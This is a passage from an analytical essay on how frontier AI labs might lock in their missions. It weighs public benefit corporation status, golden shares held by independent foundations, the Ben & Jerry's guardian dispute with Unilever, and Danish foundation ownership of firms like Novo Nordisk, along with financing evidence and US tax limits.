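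Fisch and Solomon (2021), in *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, read the purpose statements of the most economically significant public benefit corporations and found most of the statements too vague to have legal force, or even to show whether managers were keeping to the mission. They propose requiring a purpose specific enough to assess, along with meaningful limits on conversion back to an ordinary corporation. A lab might promise, for example, to have outsiders test every new model before release and to publish the results. Such a promise about process should stay relevant longer than one about particular models or technical thresholds, which could be obsolete within a year.

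### What venture funding shows about the cost

PBC status did not shut companies out of mainstream venture capital. Dorff and colleagues collected data on 707 funding rounds raised by 295 Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019. The companies raised more than $2.5 billion in total, although ten of them took over half of it. Much of the money came from conventional investors, including Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz. Nine of the ten investors involved in the largest total amount of funding pursued ordinary profit.

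PBCs did raise smaller rounds. For the comparison, Dorff and colleagues took every investment by firms that had backed at least one PBC, leaving out individual "angel" investors:

| Stage of funding | Median round, PBCs | Median round, other companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerator or incubator | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
| Early venture | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
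| Later venture | $5 million | $21 million |
| All stages | $2 million | $2.9 million |

The gap remained after adjusting for funding stage, company age, industry and year. The estimates imply that when a round is twice as large, the odds that the company raising it is a PBC are about 15% lower.

This is weaker evidence of a higher cost of capital than it appears, because the size of a round doesn't show what share of the company was sold. A company that raises $5 million at a pre-money valuation of $45 million sells 10% of itself, and so does one that raises $21 million at $189 million. The PBCs may simply have needed less money. The later-stage figure also rests on only 75 PBC deals. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out investors that never backed a PBC, who may include those that disliked the form most. Dorff and colleagues think investors may have been limiting their exposure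 to an unfamiliar kind of company, but they do not claim to have shown this.

Competition for startups may explain why profit-seeking investors accept this legal form at all. Annual venture investment in the United States grew from $7.3 billion in 1995 to nearly $120 billion in 2018, and the supply of excellent startups did not keep up. An investor who badly wants a stake in one may accept the founders' choice of legal form, just as they may accept a smaller stake or weaker control rights.

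Frontier labs fit this explanation well. Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026 was about 25 times what the 295 companies raised in seven years. Its investors accepted both a mission clause and a trust with power over the board, so the clause alone cannot have deterred them much, though they might have paid more without it. Sam Altman said in May 2025 that raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company", but a nonprofit also controlled OpenAI, and that control probably worried investors more than a duty to balance profit with other interests.

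### The record of listed PBCs

Until about 2021, most PBCs were private, partly because people assumed that stock-market investors would avoid them, according to ImpactAlpha's *A stock market test for stakeholder capitalism*. Laureate Education, a university operator, became the first to list, in February 2017. Of the nineteen that had traded by the end of 2023, nine held an ordinary IPO, five merged with a listed shell company, two listed existing shares directly, and three were already public when they became PBCs.

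Lemonade, an insurer that listed in 2020, closed its first day of trading 139% above its offer price, the best debut of that year according to Fisch and Solomon. Investors evidently did not shun it. But the jump is not evidence that Lemonade raised money cheaply, because it had sold its new shares for less than half the closing price.

Dammann provides a better comparison by matching each of 17 listed PBCs with twenty ordinary Delaware companies of similar size that had been public for the same number of years. One of his measures is Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. The PBCs averaged 3.87 and the ordinary companies 3.17, though the PBCs' average should have been lower if investors discounted them heavily. The difference is not statistically significant, and 17 companies are too few to rule out a moderate discount. Founders who expected a large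 discount may also have avoided the form, which would have kept their companies out of the sample.

The PBCs did differ in their financing, with book leverage (debt relative to assets) about half that of the ordinary companies. Dammann suggests that this fits their broader goals, because a company with less debt has more freedom to spend on goals other than profit. A frontier lab that borrowed heavily for data centres would have less of that freedom, since its lenders would expect payment regardless of its mission.

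Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, listed in 2013 as an ordinary company and converted to a PBC in 2021, about six months after Delaware lowered the vote required to convert. Fisch and Solomon identify it as the first PBC in the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies. Founders who choose the form at the start do so before outside investors arrive, but Veeva's stockholders already owned their shares and stood to lose if the price fell. Holders of a majority of the votes must have expected the loss to be small or worth bearing. Perhaps they trusted the directors or expected them to change very little.

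### A signal or a useful permission

Fisch and Solomon favour the second explanation for PBCs in general, arguing that the form is mostly a signal because shareholders still elect the directors and can sell their shares if profits disappoint. On this view, a PBC's commitment is only as strong as its shareholders' willingness to give up money. Their main examples do not quite prove this, since Etsy never became a PBC and Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's a decade before the first benefit-corporation law. The cases show that owners can put heavy pressure on directors, but not whether a mission clause would have helped the directors resist it.

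*A Strong First Step* (2026), an article defending the form, takes the opposite view, arguing that boards which take the balancing duty seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not just its effect on profit. This is true, but the boards that need watching are those that don't take the duty seriously. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation on how company law governs AI, describes the legal position more exactly, stating that corporate form "confers discretion without directing its exercise".

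The value of that discretion depends on who chooses the directors. If ordinary shareholders do, Fisch and Solomon are largely right, and the clause will last until it costs those shareholders money. The clause is much more valuable when a guardian chooses the directors. Anthropic's trust elects a majority of the board, and in an ordinary corporation a shareholder could accuse those directors of breaching their duty whenever they openly put the public ahead of profit. The PBC statute removes most of that threat. A lab that plans to give a guardian power over its board should therefore adopt the clause too, and the financing evidence gives it little reason to fear the financial cost.

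## Veto shares held by an independent guardian

The people who control a company's votes can remove its mission clause. A veto share, or golden share, lets an independent holder block this. European governments used such shares in the 1980s to keep a say in how new owners ran the state-owned companies they had bought. Thomas describes how founders in the United States have adapted them for public benefit corporations (PBCs).

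### How the model divides votes and money

In the golden share model, managers hold the votes, investors hold most of the claim on profit, and a foundation holds a single share that carries a veto:

| Type of share | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voting common stock | Founders, managers and sometimes other insiders | All ordinary votes, including the election of directors | Generally none |
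| Non-voting common stock | Staff, as part of their pay | None | Dividends up to a limit, such as 10% of earnings |
| Preferred stock | Outside investors | None, except approval of some major decisions | Dividends and buy-backs, usually up to a cap |
| Golden share | An independent foundation | A veto over a sale, a change of purpose and changes to share rights | None |

Thomas found only two American companies that used the model, and both adopted their charters in 2018. Ziel makes clothing on demand to avoid waste, and Creative Action Network sells artists' designs for social causes. The Purpose Foundation, a Swiss body set up in 2015, is the model's main promoter and offers to hold golden shares for such companies. The foundation's charter requires it to veto any sale, and any change that would let people with voting rights also collect the profits.

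Managers cannot get around the veto by selling their voting shares to an outsider. If they try, the company must buy the shares back at their par value, usually a fraction of a cent each.

### An attempted sale, from offer to veto

Suppose a large technology company offers $40 billion for a lab with this structure and plans to close its safety team. The lab's directors could refuse, since PBC law lets them weigh the public's interests against the price. But they like the offer and sign a merger agreement that is conditional on the necessary approvals.

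The preferred stockholders vote for the merger because a sale would pay them first. So do the managers, perhaps because the buyer has promised them well-paid jobs. The lab then asks the foundation for its consent. The foundation only has to establish that the deal is a sale of the company. Its charter then requires it to refuse, so the merger can't close. The foundation does not have to judge whether $40 billion is a good price or whether the buyer can be trusted.

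The buyer has few ways around the veto. Investors may freely sell it their preferred stock, but that stock does not elect directors. The foundation can also veto abolishing the golden share or selling the lab's assets. The buyer could still hire most of the researchers and pay for a licence to use the models, which the veto probably would not cover unless a court treated the licence as a sale of assets. A lab whose value lies mainly in its staff is therefore less secure than a manufacturer with the same golden share.

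### What Delaware courts would probably enforce

No court had ruled on the model as a whole when Thomas examined its parts in 2022. Separating votes from profit is lawful, since Delaware law expressly allows non-voting shares. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, sold only such shares to the public when it listed in 2017.

The veto also appears legally sound. American cases on golden shares mostly concern lenders with a veto over a borrower's bankruptcy filing. Federal courts have refused to enforce some of these vetoes because public policy protects the right to file. No similar policy gives stockholders a right to sell a company or rewrite its charter, so a lab's veto should be enforceable if it doesn't let the foundation block a bankruptcy filing.

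A foundation might hesitate to block a lucrative sale because a stockholder who controls a company owes duties to the other stockholders. Thomas argues that a holder with one narrow veto does not control the company, and that a controller's duties arise when it approves a deal, not when it blocks one. The second argument now looks weaker, because Fried and Reiter cite a 2024 legal analysis which concludes that controllers can owe duties when they block a board's decision. The foundation's best protection is therefore that it has too little power to count as a controller.

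The rules against selling managers' shares are less certain to survive a court challenge. Delaware courts enforce such rules only if they are reasonable and serve a legitimate corporate purpose, and in 1938 and 1949 they struck down some that seemed to benefit only the people in charge. A PBC could argue that protecting its mission is a legitimate purpose, but a permanent ban on selling to outsiders is an extreme way to do that. A company also may not buy back shares mainly to keep its managers in power.

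Thomas suggests replacing these rules with a right of first refusal, which lets the lab match any outside offer. This is much more likely to hold up in court, but it could be expensive. If an outsider offers a founder $500 million for voting shares, the lab must pay the same amount to stop the outsider from buying them.

### Why a veto cannot make managers spend on safety

The golden share keeps the company's promise in the charter, but it does not oblige anyone to carry it out. Suppose the lab's managers cut its safety budget from $200 million to $50 million. The foundation can't veto the cut, because they haven't sold the company or amended its charter. Thomas makes the same point with a manufacturer that promises sustainable production and then switches to cheaper, dirtier materials.

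Extending the veto to budgets would help only in part. The guardian could reject this budget, but the managers would write the next one too. They could restore the $200 million and spend it on projects that do little for safety. The OpenAI Foundation's power to halt a release gives managers a reason to do the testing that a release depends on, but much less reason to fund research that might matter in ten years. A guardian can sometimes trade its consent for spending, but only when managers want something it can block.

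The model also makes bad managers hard to remove. Investors cannot vote for directors, and the foundation usually has no say in appointments, so managers can choose successors for their loyalty rather than their ability. In an ordinary company, investors could at least replace managers who had neglected both the mission and the business.

Managers can also enrich themselves through their salaries, because the charter limits only their dividends. Directors who set their own pay must normally prove in court that it is fair, unless informed and disinterested stockholders have approved it. In this model only insiders have ordinary votes, so the directors can have the other insiders vote on each person's pay without involving investors.

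Finally, the arrangement depends on the guardian. The charters set such strict conditions for holding the golden share that Thomas suspected only the Purpose Foundation met them. If the foundation closed or changed its policies, a company might have to redeem the share and lose the protection. The foundation could also raise its fees, since its clients would have no other guardian to turn to.

### The financing record

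Investors in the two American companies gave up much of their possible profit as well as their votes. Under terms like those in the charters, the company buys back preferred shares for up to five times their original price, starting after five years and using 30% of its after-tax earnings. If an investor puts in $2 million and the company later earns $3 million a year after tax, the investor receives $900,000 a year up to a total of $10 million, and the last payment arrives about 16 years after the investment.

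Five times the original investment would be a good result from one company, but a venture fund needs its successes to pay for its failures. If a fund invests equally in five companies and four fail completely, a fivefold return on the fifth only gives the fund its money back. The terms would suit a frontier lab even less, because the buy-backs come out of earnings and the lab may lose money for years.

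Ziel's founder, Marleen Vogelaar, had a record that should have attracted investors. Vogelaar had co-founded Shapeways, a 3D-printing company that raised $46.3 million during Vogelaar's time there, partly from leading venture firms. Yet Ziel appears to have found only three equity investors in about five years, and it offered loan-like terms, with 30% of its cash flow going to repayment. The two companies were in different businesses, though, and investors may have liked 3D printing more than clothing.

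Sharetribe, a Finnish company that makes software for online marketplaces, chose a golden share to move away from venture capital. In an essay that Thomas cites, co-founder Juho Makkonen wrote that companies such as Etsy, Airbnb and Lyft "can't escape the profit-maximizing paradigm" of venture investors and the stock market. Unlike a frontier lab, a software business of Sharetribe's size can grow on modest sums from sympathetic investors. Its choice therefore shows that some founders value the model, but it is little evidence of whether a lab could afford it.

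Most of the capital cost in these cases probably comes from the capped returns and missing votes, not from the veto itself. A lab could issue a golden share and still sell investors ordinary preferred stock with no cap. The investors would lose the chance to sell the whole company, but this may matter little if they expect it to go public. Anthropic, for example, already had few possible buyers at its last private valuation of $965 billion.

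For a lab that large, the veto over a change of purpose matters more than the veto over a sale. It fixes the main weakness of a PBC charter, which is that a simple majority of the votes can otherwise amend it. xAI quietly dropped its PBC status in 2024, but with such a guardian it would have needed the guardian's consent.

### Thomas's three remedies

Thomas's most ambitious proposal is to write measurable social targets, called impact metrics, into the company's charter and bylaws. For example, a lab might promise to use a fifth of its research computing for safety. If an independent expert found that the lab had fallen short, preferred stockholders could demand faster repayment or vote in the next election of directors. These powers would give managers a personal reason to pursue the mission.

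The temporary votes would need enough weight to affect elections. If founders hold 10 million voting shares and investors hold 2 million preferred shares, the founders win every election. The company can fix this at the start by issuing the founders only 1 million shares, or by giving each preferred share several votes.

The harder problem is that nothing obliges investors to use those votes to support the company's mission, although Thomas argues that they could only steer the company back towards it. If a frontier lab missed a safety target, investors who want less spending on safety could gain temporary power over the board. This danger would be smaller if, as Thomas suggests, a body outside investors' control, such as a workers' council, chose the candidates.

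A simpler remedy is to require investors' consent for executive pay. This would stop managers from overpaying themselves, but it would not make them spend more on safety.

The last proposal replaces the foundation with a voting trust, in which a trustee holds the golden share and must vote as the trust agreement requires. Delaware has set no time limit on such trusts since 1994. Almost anyone can serve as trustee, so the company would no longer depend on one foundation in Switzerland. Any stockholder could sue if the trustee failed to veto a forbidden deal.

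The trustee would have no discretion, which would make the trust reliable but inflexible. A lab running out of money might serve its mission best by selling itself to a more careful rival, but the trustee would still have to block the sale.

### Ben & Jerry's: a guardian with discretion

Ben & Jerry's independent directors had much more discretion than the Purpose Foundation, and their authority extended to ordinary business. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started the company in Vermont in 1978 and ran it for social causes as well as profit. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and potential buyers became interested.

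When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an eleven-seat board on which it would fill only two seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. Unilever appointed the chief executive, who ran everything outside the independent directors' authority over the social mission and the brand. Those directors could block licensing deals and other uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity, and they directed the company's charitable giving.

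For about two decades, the two sides kept their disagreements private. The directors say Unilever abandoned a plan in 2008 to close a Vermont factory after they objected that the closure would violate the social mission. If so, they protected the mission at some cost to the owner, as they were meant to under the arrangement.

The public dispute concerned sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Avi Zinger had held the licence to make and sell the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s, and his business also sold it in the territories. In about 2014, activists began pressing the board to end those sales. In July 2020, the directors instructed management to plan a withdrawal from Israeli settlements. But Israeli law forbids companies from discriminating between customers by location, so Zinger could not easily stop selling in the settlements alone.

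On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The announcement included a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, had added this promise against the directors' wishes, and they told NBC that the statement did not reflect their position.

Unilever's market value soon fell by almost $10 billion, though the company had published disappointing results around the same time. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Other consequences are easier to trace to the dispute. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Zinger sued for breach of contract,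 and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation.

In June 2022, Unilever settled with Zinger by permanently giving him the rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had tried to end sales in the territories, but Zinger now owned the local business instead of holding a licence that was about to expire.

The directors sued Unilever the next month, arguing that it could not transfer the brand without their consent. In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It also agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, and the two sides later set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years. The directors did not stop the sales, but they obtained promises worth at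 least $25 million in total.

The settlement led to new disputes. Unilever rejected the groups that Mittal chose in 2023, and an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable. The directors sued again in November 2024, partly over Unilever's refusal to let them speak publicly about Israel. In June 2025, Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year. By the end of the year, it had spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner then used the bylaw changes described earlier to remove the independent directors from the board.

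### Fried and Reiter's argument about AI labs

Fried and Reiter use the case to warn investors in OpenAI and Anthropic. Their argument has five steps:

1. Both labs raise money from investors who want profit, then let people whom those investors did not choose decide, directly or indirectly, how much profit to give up.
2. Benefiting humanity is such an open-ended goal that a lab cannot reward guardians for achieving it, as it can reward managers for raising the share price.
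3. Without rewards or any risk of removal by investors, guardians may do too little, by giving in to commercial pressure, or too much, by starting fights that damage the company.
4. At Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, where investors could not remove the guardians, the guardians harmed or endangered investors and set back their own cause.
5. Guardians and circumstances change over the decades, so a sensible board today does not guarantee a sensible one later.

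Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians whom investors cannot remove are a serious risk, and that a removal power such as Anthropic's failsafe reduces it. They expect any company that installs guardians in future to give investors such a power. They also doubt that guardians at one or two labs would do the public much good, because rivals would pursue whatever profitable projects those labs gave up.

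### Had anyone used such guardians before?

Fried and Reiter say that Ben & Jerry's was the only company to use a guardian of this kind before the AI labs did. This is true only under a narrow definition. They exclude Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia because those companies have no outside investors seeking a financial return. They exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk because their controlling bodies depend on the companies' profits, so the guardians and investors want much the same thing.

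Their count also leaves out Ziel and Creative Action Network. Both companies had a social purpose, could sell shares to outside investors, and gave a foundation a veto that those investors could not remove. The veto could also hurt investors badly, since a sale is often their best chance of a large profit. These two companies and Sharetribe all count if a guardian is anyone independent who can block investors for the sake of a mission.

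Fried and Reiter could reply that the guardians they discuss decide how much profit to sacrifice, while the Purpose Foundation only follows instructions. This difference is real, and because both public failures involved guardians with wide discretion, they are weak evidence about the danger of a veto with fixed instructions. But the golden share companies do not prove that such a veto is safe, because they were small and Thomas studied the American ones only about three years after they adopted their charters.

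### Replies to the argument

Guardians who cannot be rewarded or removed can sometimes resist pressure better. Judges often have secure jobs and receive no bonus for good decisions for this reason. But judges apply detailed law, and higher courts can correct them. A lab that gives its guardians similar independence should probably also give them a narrow remit and a way to settle disputes about it.

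Ben & Jerry's directors had a limited remit but apparently no quick way to settle disputes about it. The governing documents tied them to the company's historical causes, such as sustainability and support for nonprofits, and described the mission as nonpartisan. Fried and Reiter themselves argue that the decision on Israel went beyond this mission. If so, the directors exceeded their remit rather than pursuing it too far, and nobody ruled promptly on whether they had the power to make the decision. An arbitrator able to decide within a month might have prevented most of the damage.

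Two cases are also too few to show how often guardians fail. Ben & Jerry's directors worked with Unilever for about 21 years before the announcement, and lawsuits get more attention than years without conflict. Fried acknowledged to Gioino that Anthropic's arrangement is untested, and said others might copy it if it works for 10 or 15 years. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who left OpenAI after its crisis to found their own AI companies, did not install guardians. That fits Fried and Reiter's prediction, but founders may avoid guardians simply because they want to keep control.

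The argument is mainly about the risk to investors, and Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors cannot remove. A guardian could cost investors $10 billion and still be worth having if it prevented a much larger loss to the public. A guardian may have more chances to prevent such a loss at a frontier lab than at an ice cream company.

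The failsafe involves the same conflict of interests. Fried and Reiter accept that it makes guardians more likely to do too little, but they think investors would hesitate to use it when humanity was actually at risk. This assumes that investors would recognise the danger. If the guardians believed a model was dangerous and most investors disagreed, the investors could in good faith remove them during the kind of dispute they were there to settle.

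## Foundations that own operating companies

A foundation that holds most of a company's votes can stop a sale, as a guardian with a veto can, but it can also choose the directors, which the guardian cannot. Such foundations are rare in the United States and common in northern Europe, especially in Denmark, where they control the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the shipping company A. P. Møller-Maersk and the brewer Carlsberg.

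*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) calls these owners industrial foundations. A typical one begins when the founder of a successful company, late in life, gives a controlling stake to a new nonprofit. Danish law makes the gift irrevocable. The foundation has no shareholders, so nobody can buy it or vote out its board. The founder picks the first directors, who then usually choose their own successors. The Carlsberg Foundation is one exception, because the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints its whole board.

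### How a small stake carries most of the votes

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns its stake in Novo Nordisk through a holding company, Novo Holdings. It has all of the A shares, which carry ten votes each. The public can buy B shares, which carry one vote for the same claim on profit. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, a page on the company's website, gives the holdings as of November 2024, from which the outside investors' part follows:

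| Holding | Share of capital | Share of votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation's A shares | 24.07% | 76.02% |
| Foundation's B shares | 3.98% | 1.26% |
| Other investors' B shares | 71.95% | 22.72% |

The latest totals, in Novo Holdings' *Our organisational structure*, are almost the same, at 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes. The Foundation's articles require it to keep control and forbid it from selling the A shares or giving up the difference in voting rights.

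A foundation with ten-vote shares can let its stake fall a long way before it loses its majority. Suppose it owns a fraction f of the company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. It has a majority as long as

10f > 1 − f

which means that f must be greater than 1/11, or about 9.1%. If the foundation owns 10 shares and outsiders own 100, each side has 100 votes.

This leaves room for many funding rounds. If a lab's foundation starts with all the shares and each round sells 20% of the company, the foundation owns 10.7% after ten rounds and loses its majority of the votes in the eleventh. With ordinary shares, it would lose that majority in the fourth. If the Novo Nordisk Foundation bought no new shares, Novo Nordisk could issue B shares equal to about 1.7 times all its existing shares before the Foundation lost its majority.

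The Novo Nordisk Foundation has a majority of the votes in Novo Nordisk and can block any change to the company's articles, but it normally needs outside investors' support to make one. According to the *Corporate governance* chapter of Novo Nordisk's annual report, a change requires two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting. A similar rule at a lab would reassure investors that the foundation could not rewrite their rights on its own.

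Dilution also reduces how much the foundation loses by putting the mission first. If the foundation makes the imaginary lab give up the $5 billion a year that its dangerous model would earn, it bears about $1.4 billion of the annual loss with 28.1% of the shares, but only about $450 million with 1/11. Other shareholders bear the rest. Investors therefore have more reason to fear that a diluted foundation will put the mission first.

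### How Novo Nordisk's Foundation uses its power, and who supervises it

An extraordinary shareholders' meeting in November 2025 left Novo Nordisk with five shareholder-elected directors, four of them new, including the chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen. Three of the five had ties to the Foundation or its holding company, so independent directors were in the minority. Outside investors own about 72% of the shares but could not have prevented this, because the Foundation has enough votes to decide any ordinary election. The board promised to restore an independent majority at the next annual meeting, and Novo Nordisk now counts five of its eight shareholder-elected directors as independent.

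A foundation could use the same power to replace a lab's directors for neglecting safety or, just as quickly, for spending more on it than the foundation wanted. The lab's mission would therefore depend heavily on the foundation's own board.

In Denmark, a government agency lightly supervises the foundation's board. It checks whether the foundation obeys the law and its own charter (Thomsen 2018, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*). The agency can demand information, appoint an outside auditor and refuse changes to the charter, but it cannot overrule business decisions. It can remove foundation directors for gross violations, though Hansmann and Thomsen know of only one recent case. Private parties generally have no standing to sue over mismanagement.

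The directors have little financial reason to do the job well or badly. In Hansmann and Thomsen's sample, they earn about $13,000 a year on average, with no bonus for profits, and their average age is 64. Hansmann and Thomsen suspect that many work hard because they see themselves as the founder's heirs. Directors at a lab may feel the same way, but if they don't, an agency that checks only whether the foundation obeys the law would offer little protection. It can easily tell whether a foundation has sold shares that it must keep, but not whether the foundation has done enough to benefit humanity.

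### Hershey's abandoned sale

A charitable trust that supports a school founded by Milton Hershey held most of the votes in Hershey, the American chocolate company. In July 2002, the trustees announced a plan to give up control by selling the stake and spreading the money across other investments. The share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30, according to *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008). Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because it would harm the local community. He obtained a preliminary injunction, the trustees soon abandoned the plan, and the price fell to $65.00.

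Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale of Hershey destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth, and conclude that the trust's control was holding the company back. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that this is one incident at one company, and that Hershey's shares did better than its industry and the Dow Jones index over the surrounding four years. Both can be right, because a company can beat its rivals and still be worth more to a buyer. Some of the sale premium might also have come at the town's expense, through cuts to local jobs.

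The legal dispute was about whom the trust served. The attorney general argued that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts". Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* objects that this reversed basic principles of trust law, since Hershey had meant his wealth to go first to the orphans at his school. An official who can stop a lab's foundation from abandoning its mission might likewise use that power to protect local jobs or help an election campaign.

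A foundation whose only purpose is to fund charity may serve that purpose best by selling its company. Britain's Wellcome Trust once owned a drug company, which merged with Glaxo, and the trust now only gives money away. The founders of a lab should therefore write into the foundation's charter that controlling the lab is part of its purpose, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter does for its companies, and state when the foundation may give up control.

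### What the studies found

Much of the research comes from Thomsen and his colleagues in Copenhagen. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, followed 394 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with tens of thousands of others. The growth figures below come from a separate study of Danish companies between 2000 and 2012, which Thomsen summarises:

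| Measure | Foundation-owned companies | Other companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |
| Annual growth | 4.8% | 6.7% |

Foundation-owned companies borrow less and last longer, but they grow more slowly. Over twelve years, a company growing 4.8% a year becomes 76% larger, while one growing 6.7% a year becomes 118% larger. Thomsen suggests that foundations avoid acquisitions that would dilute their control or require heavy borrowing.

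Foundation-owned companies are roughly as profitable as other companies on average, but results differ by size, which matters for a young lab. In the study that measured growth, large foundation-owned companies earned a higher return on their assets than other large companies, while small ones earned less than other small companies. German results are slightly worse. One study that Thomsen cites found a significantly lower return on equity, perhaps because the companies employed more people and borrowed less. A lab's foundation would probably be charitable, and Block, Jarchow and colleagues found in *Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany* that companies owned by charitable foundations performed worse than those owned by foundations that support the founder's family.

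Stock-market investors do not seem to demand a large discount on shares in foundation-controlled companies. Thomsen and Rose compared 171 companies listed in Copenhagen between 1996 and 1999, twenty of which were controlled by foundations. The two groups had similar risk-adjusted stock returns and similar market values relative to their assets. With only twenty companies in the foundation group, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate discount.

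Market reactions in Germany suggest that investors have some reservations about foundation ownership. Achleitner and colleagues examined 52 announcements of changes in foundations' stakes. Share prices rose on the 22 announcements that a foundation was reducing its stake, but did not fall significantly on the 30 that a foundation was increasing it. Investors may have welcomed the chance of a takeover or a larger supply of tradable shares.

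Investors have also objected to the low-vote shares this model relies on. Thomsen reports that in recent decades institutional investors refused to buy new issues, so Danish companies stopped offering them. American investors have been more willing to buy such shares from technology founders. A lab could probably find buyers too, but the Danish experience shows that this depends on where it sells the shares.

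### Why the comparisons don't show what foundations cause

Comparisons of survival rates are biased in favor of foundation-owned companies because founders rarely give a failing company to a foundation. The typical gift also comes about 30 years after the company began, so businesses that failed earlier could not become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues partly address this by looking only at companies that reached the age of 30. By age 60, 30% of the foundation-owned companies had disappeared, compared with about 80% of the others. Some bias remains because founders probably choose foundations for companies that look likely to last.

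The survival figures also count some takeovers as failures to survive. A company whose foundation refuses every offer counts as surviving, even if a buyer would have run it better. Survival is therefore a poor measure of business success, but a fairly good measure of independence, which a mission lock is meant to protect.

Takeovers also distort comparisons of profit. Hansmann and Thomsen point out that foreign companies often buy Denmark's most profitable ordinary companies, which then leave the Danish stock exchange. The foundation-owned companies stay, so they may look more profitable partly because the best ordinary companies are no longer in the comparison.

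A high return can be a sign that a company has too little capital. Suppose capital costs a company 8% a year and it has two possible $100 million projects, one returning 20% a year and the other 10%. If it can afford only the first, its return is 20% and it makes $12 million after the cost of capital. If it can afford both, its average return falls to 15%, but it makes $14 million after that cost. A company whose foundation avoids selling shares could therefore have a higher percentage return but a smaller profit.

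The most useful test would follow companies before and after they changed owners. Kuhn and Thomsen tried this by matching companies that moved to foundation ownership with similar ones that did not, and found no significant effect on performance. This result makes it less likely that foundation ownership greatly harms established companies, but it provides little evidence about companies that founders would never have put in a foundation.

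### Separate boards seem to work better

A lab may learn more from the differences among foundations than from their average performance. Hansmann and Thomsen scored 110 Danish foundations on six features, including whether the foundation had its own office, whether outsiders owned some of the company, and how many people sat on the boards of both the foundation and the company. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher. Companies earned 6.4% where no more than two people sat on both boards, compared with 3.8% where three or more did. Some overlap seemed to help, perhaps because a foundation with no one on the company's board does not know enough about the company.

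The scores in 1998 predicted profits in 2003–2008, but profits in 1998 did not predict higher scores later. This is evidence against the explanation that profitable companies might just be able to afford separate boards and offices. Foundations with higher scores also replaced chief executives more often, especially after poor results, which is a plausible way for separation to raise profits. But the link between scores and profits disappeared when Hansmann and Thomsen looked only at changes within each company, perhaps because the scores hardly changed over five years.

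Denmark's foundation-owned banks suggest a risk in having the same people direct a foundation and the company it owns. After 1988, 17 savings associations turned their banking business into companies under foundation control, and the law required most of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board. Only six of the banks survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for failing to monitor the banks. Parliament dropped the requirement in 2011.

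These results concern profit and bank failures, not safety at a lab. Still, the OpenAI Foundation's board is made up mostly of the company's own directors, so it would have to supervise itself.

Foundations can also protect managers more than they protect any mission. Dutch companies often set up foundations to hold votes as a defence against takeovers, and the companies' managers influence or control these foundations. One such foundation held 63% of the votes at Ahold, a supermarket group, and Thomsen reports that this played a role in an accounting scandal there.

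### The American limit on business holdings

US tax law limits a founder's ability to copy Novo Nordisk's ownership structure. Under Section 4943 of the Internal Revenue Code, a private foundation, usually a charity funded by one person, family or company, can own at most 20% of a company's voting stock, minus whatever its "disqualified persons" own. These include its main donors, its managers and their families. The limit can rise to 35% if an unrelated outsider has effective control of the company.

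Suppose the founder of a lab worth $100 billion keeps 10% of the shares and gives 15% to a private foundation, and every share carries one vote. The foundation may keep only 10%, so it holds $5 billion in excess shares. Once any grace period has passed, it owes an initial tax of 10% of the excess, or $500 million. If it still doesn't sell the excess in time, it owes another 200% of the excess, or $10 billion. The problem would be worse if the founder or the foundation held ten-vote shares, because the limit is based on voting power.

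Giving the foundation non-voting shares while the founder keeps control doesn't work either, because the foundation generally has to dispose of those shares if disqualified persons own more than 20% of the voting stock. The Ford family once used this arrangement, holding the votes in Ford Motor Company while the Ford Foundation held non-voting shares.

Congress passed the limit in 1969 to stop people from keeping control of a business by moving it into a foundation, according to the IRS. Legislators also worried that foundation managers would focus on the business and neglect charity. Thomsen cites Joel Fleishman, who argued that other tax rules already dealt with the abuses and that large foundations could hire separate staff for the business and the charitable work. The limit almost eliminated industrial foundations in the United States, though Hershey's trust survives.

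There are exceptions, but few would help a frontier lab:

- A foundation may own a business that is functionally related to its charitable purpose. A nonprofit research institute might qualify, but a company selling AI subscriptions to millions of customers would have a harder case.
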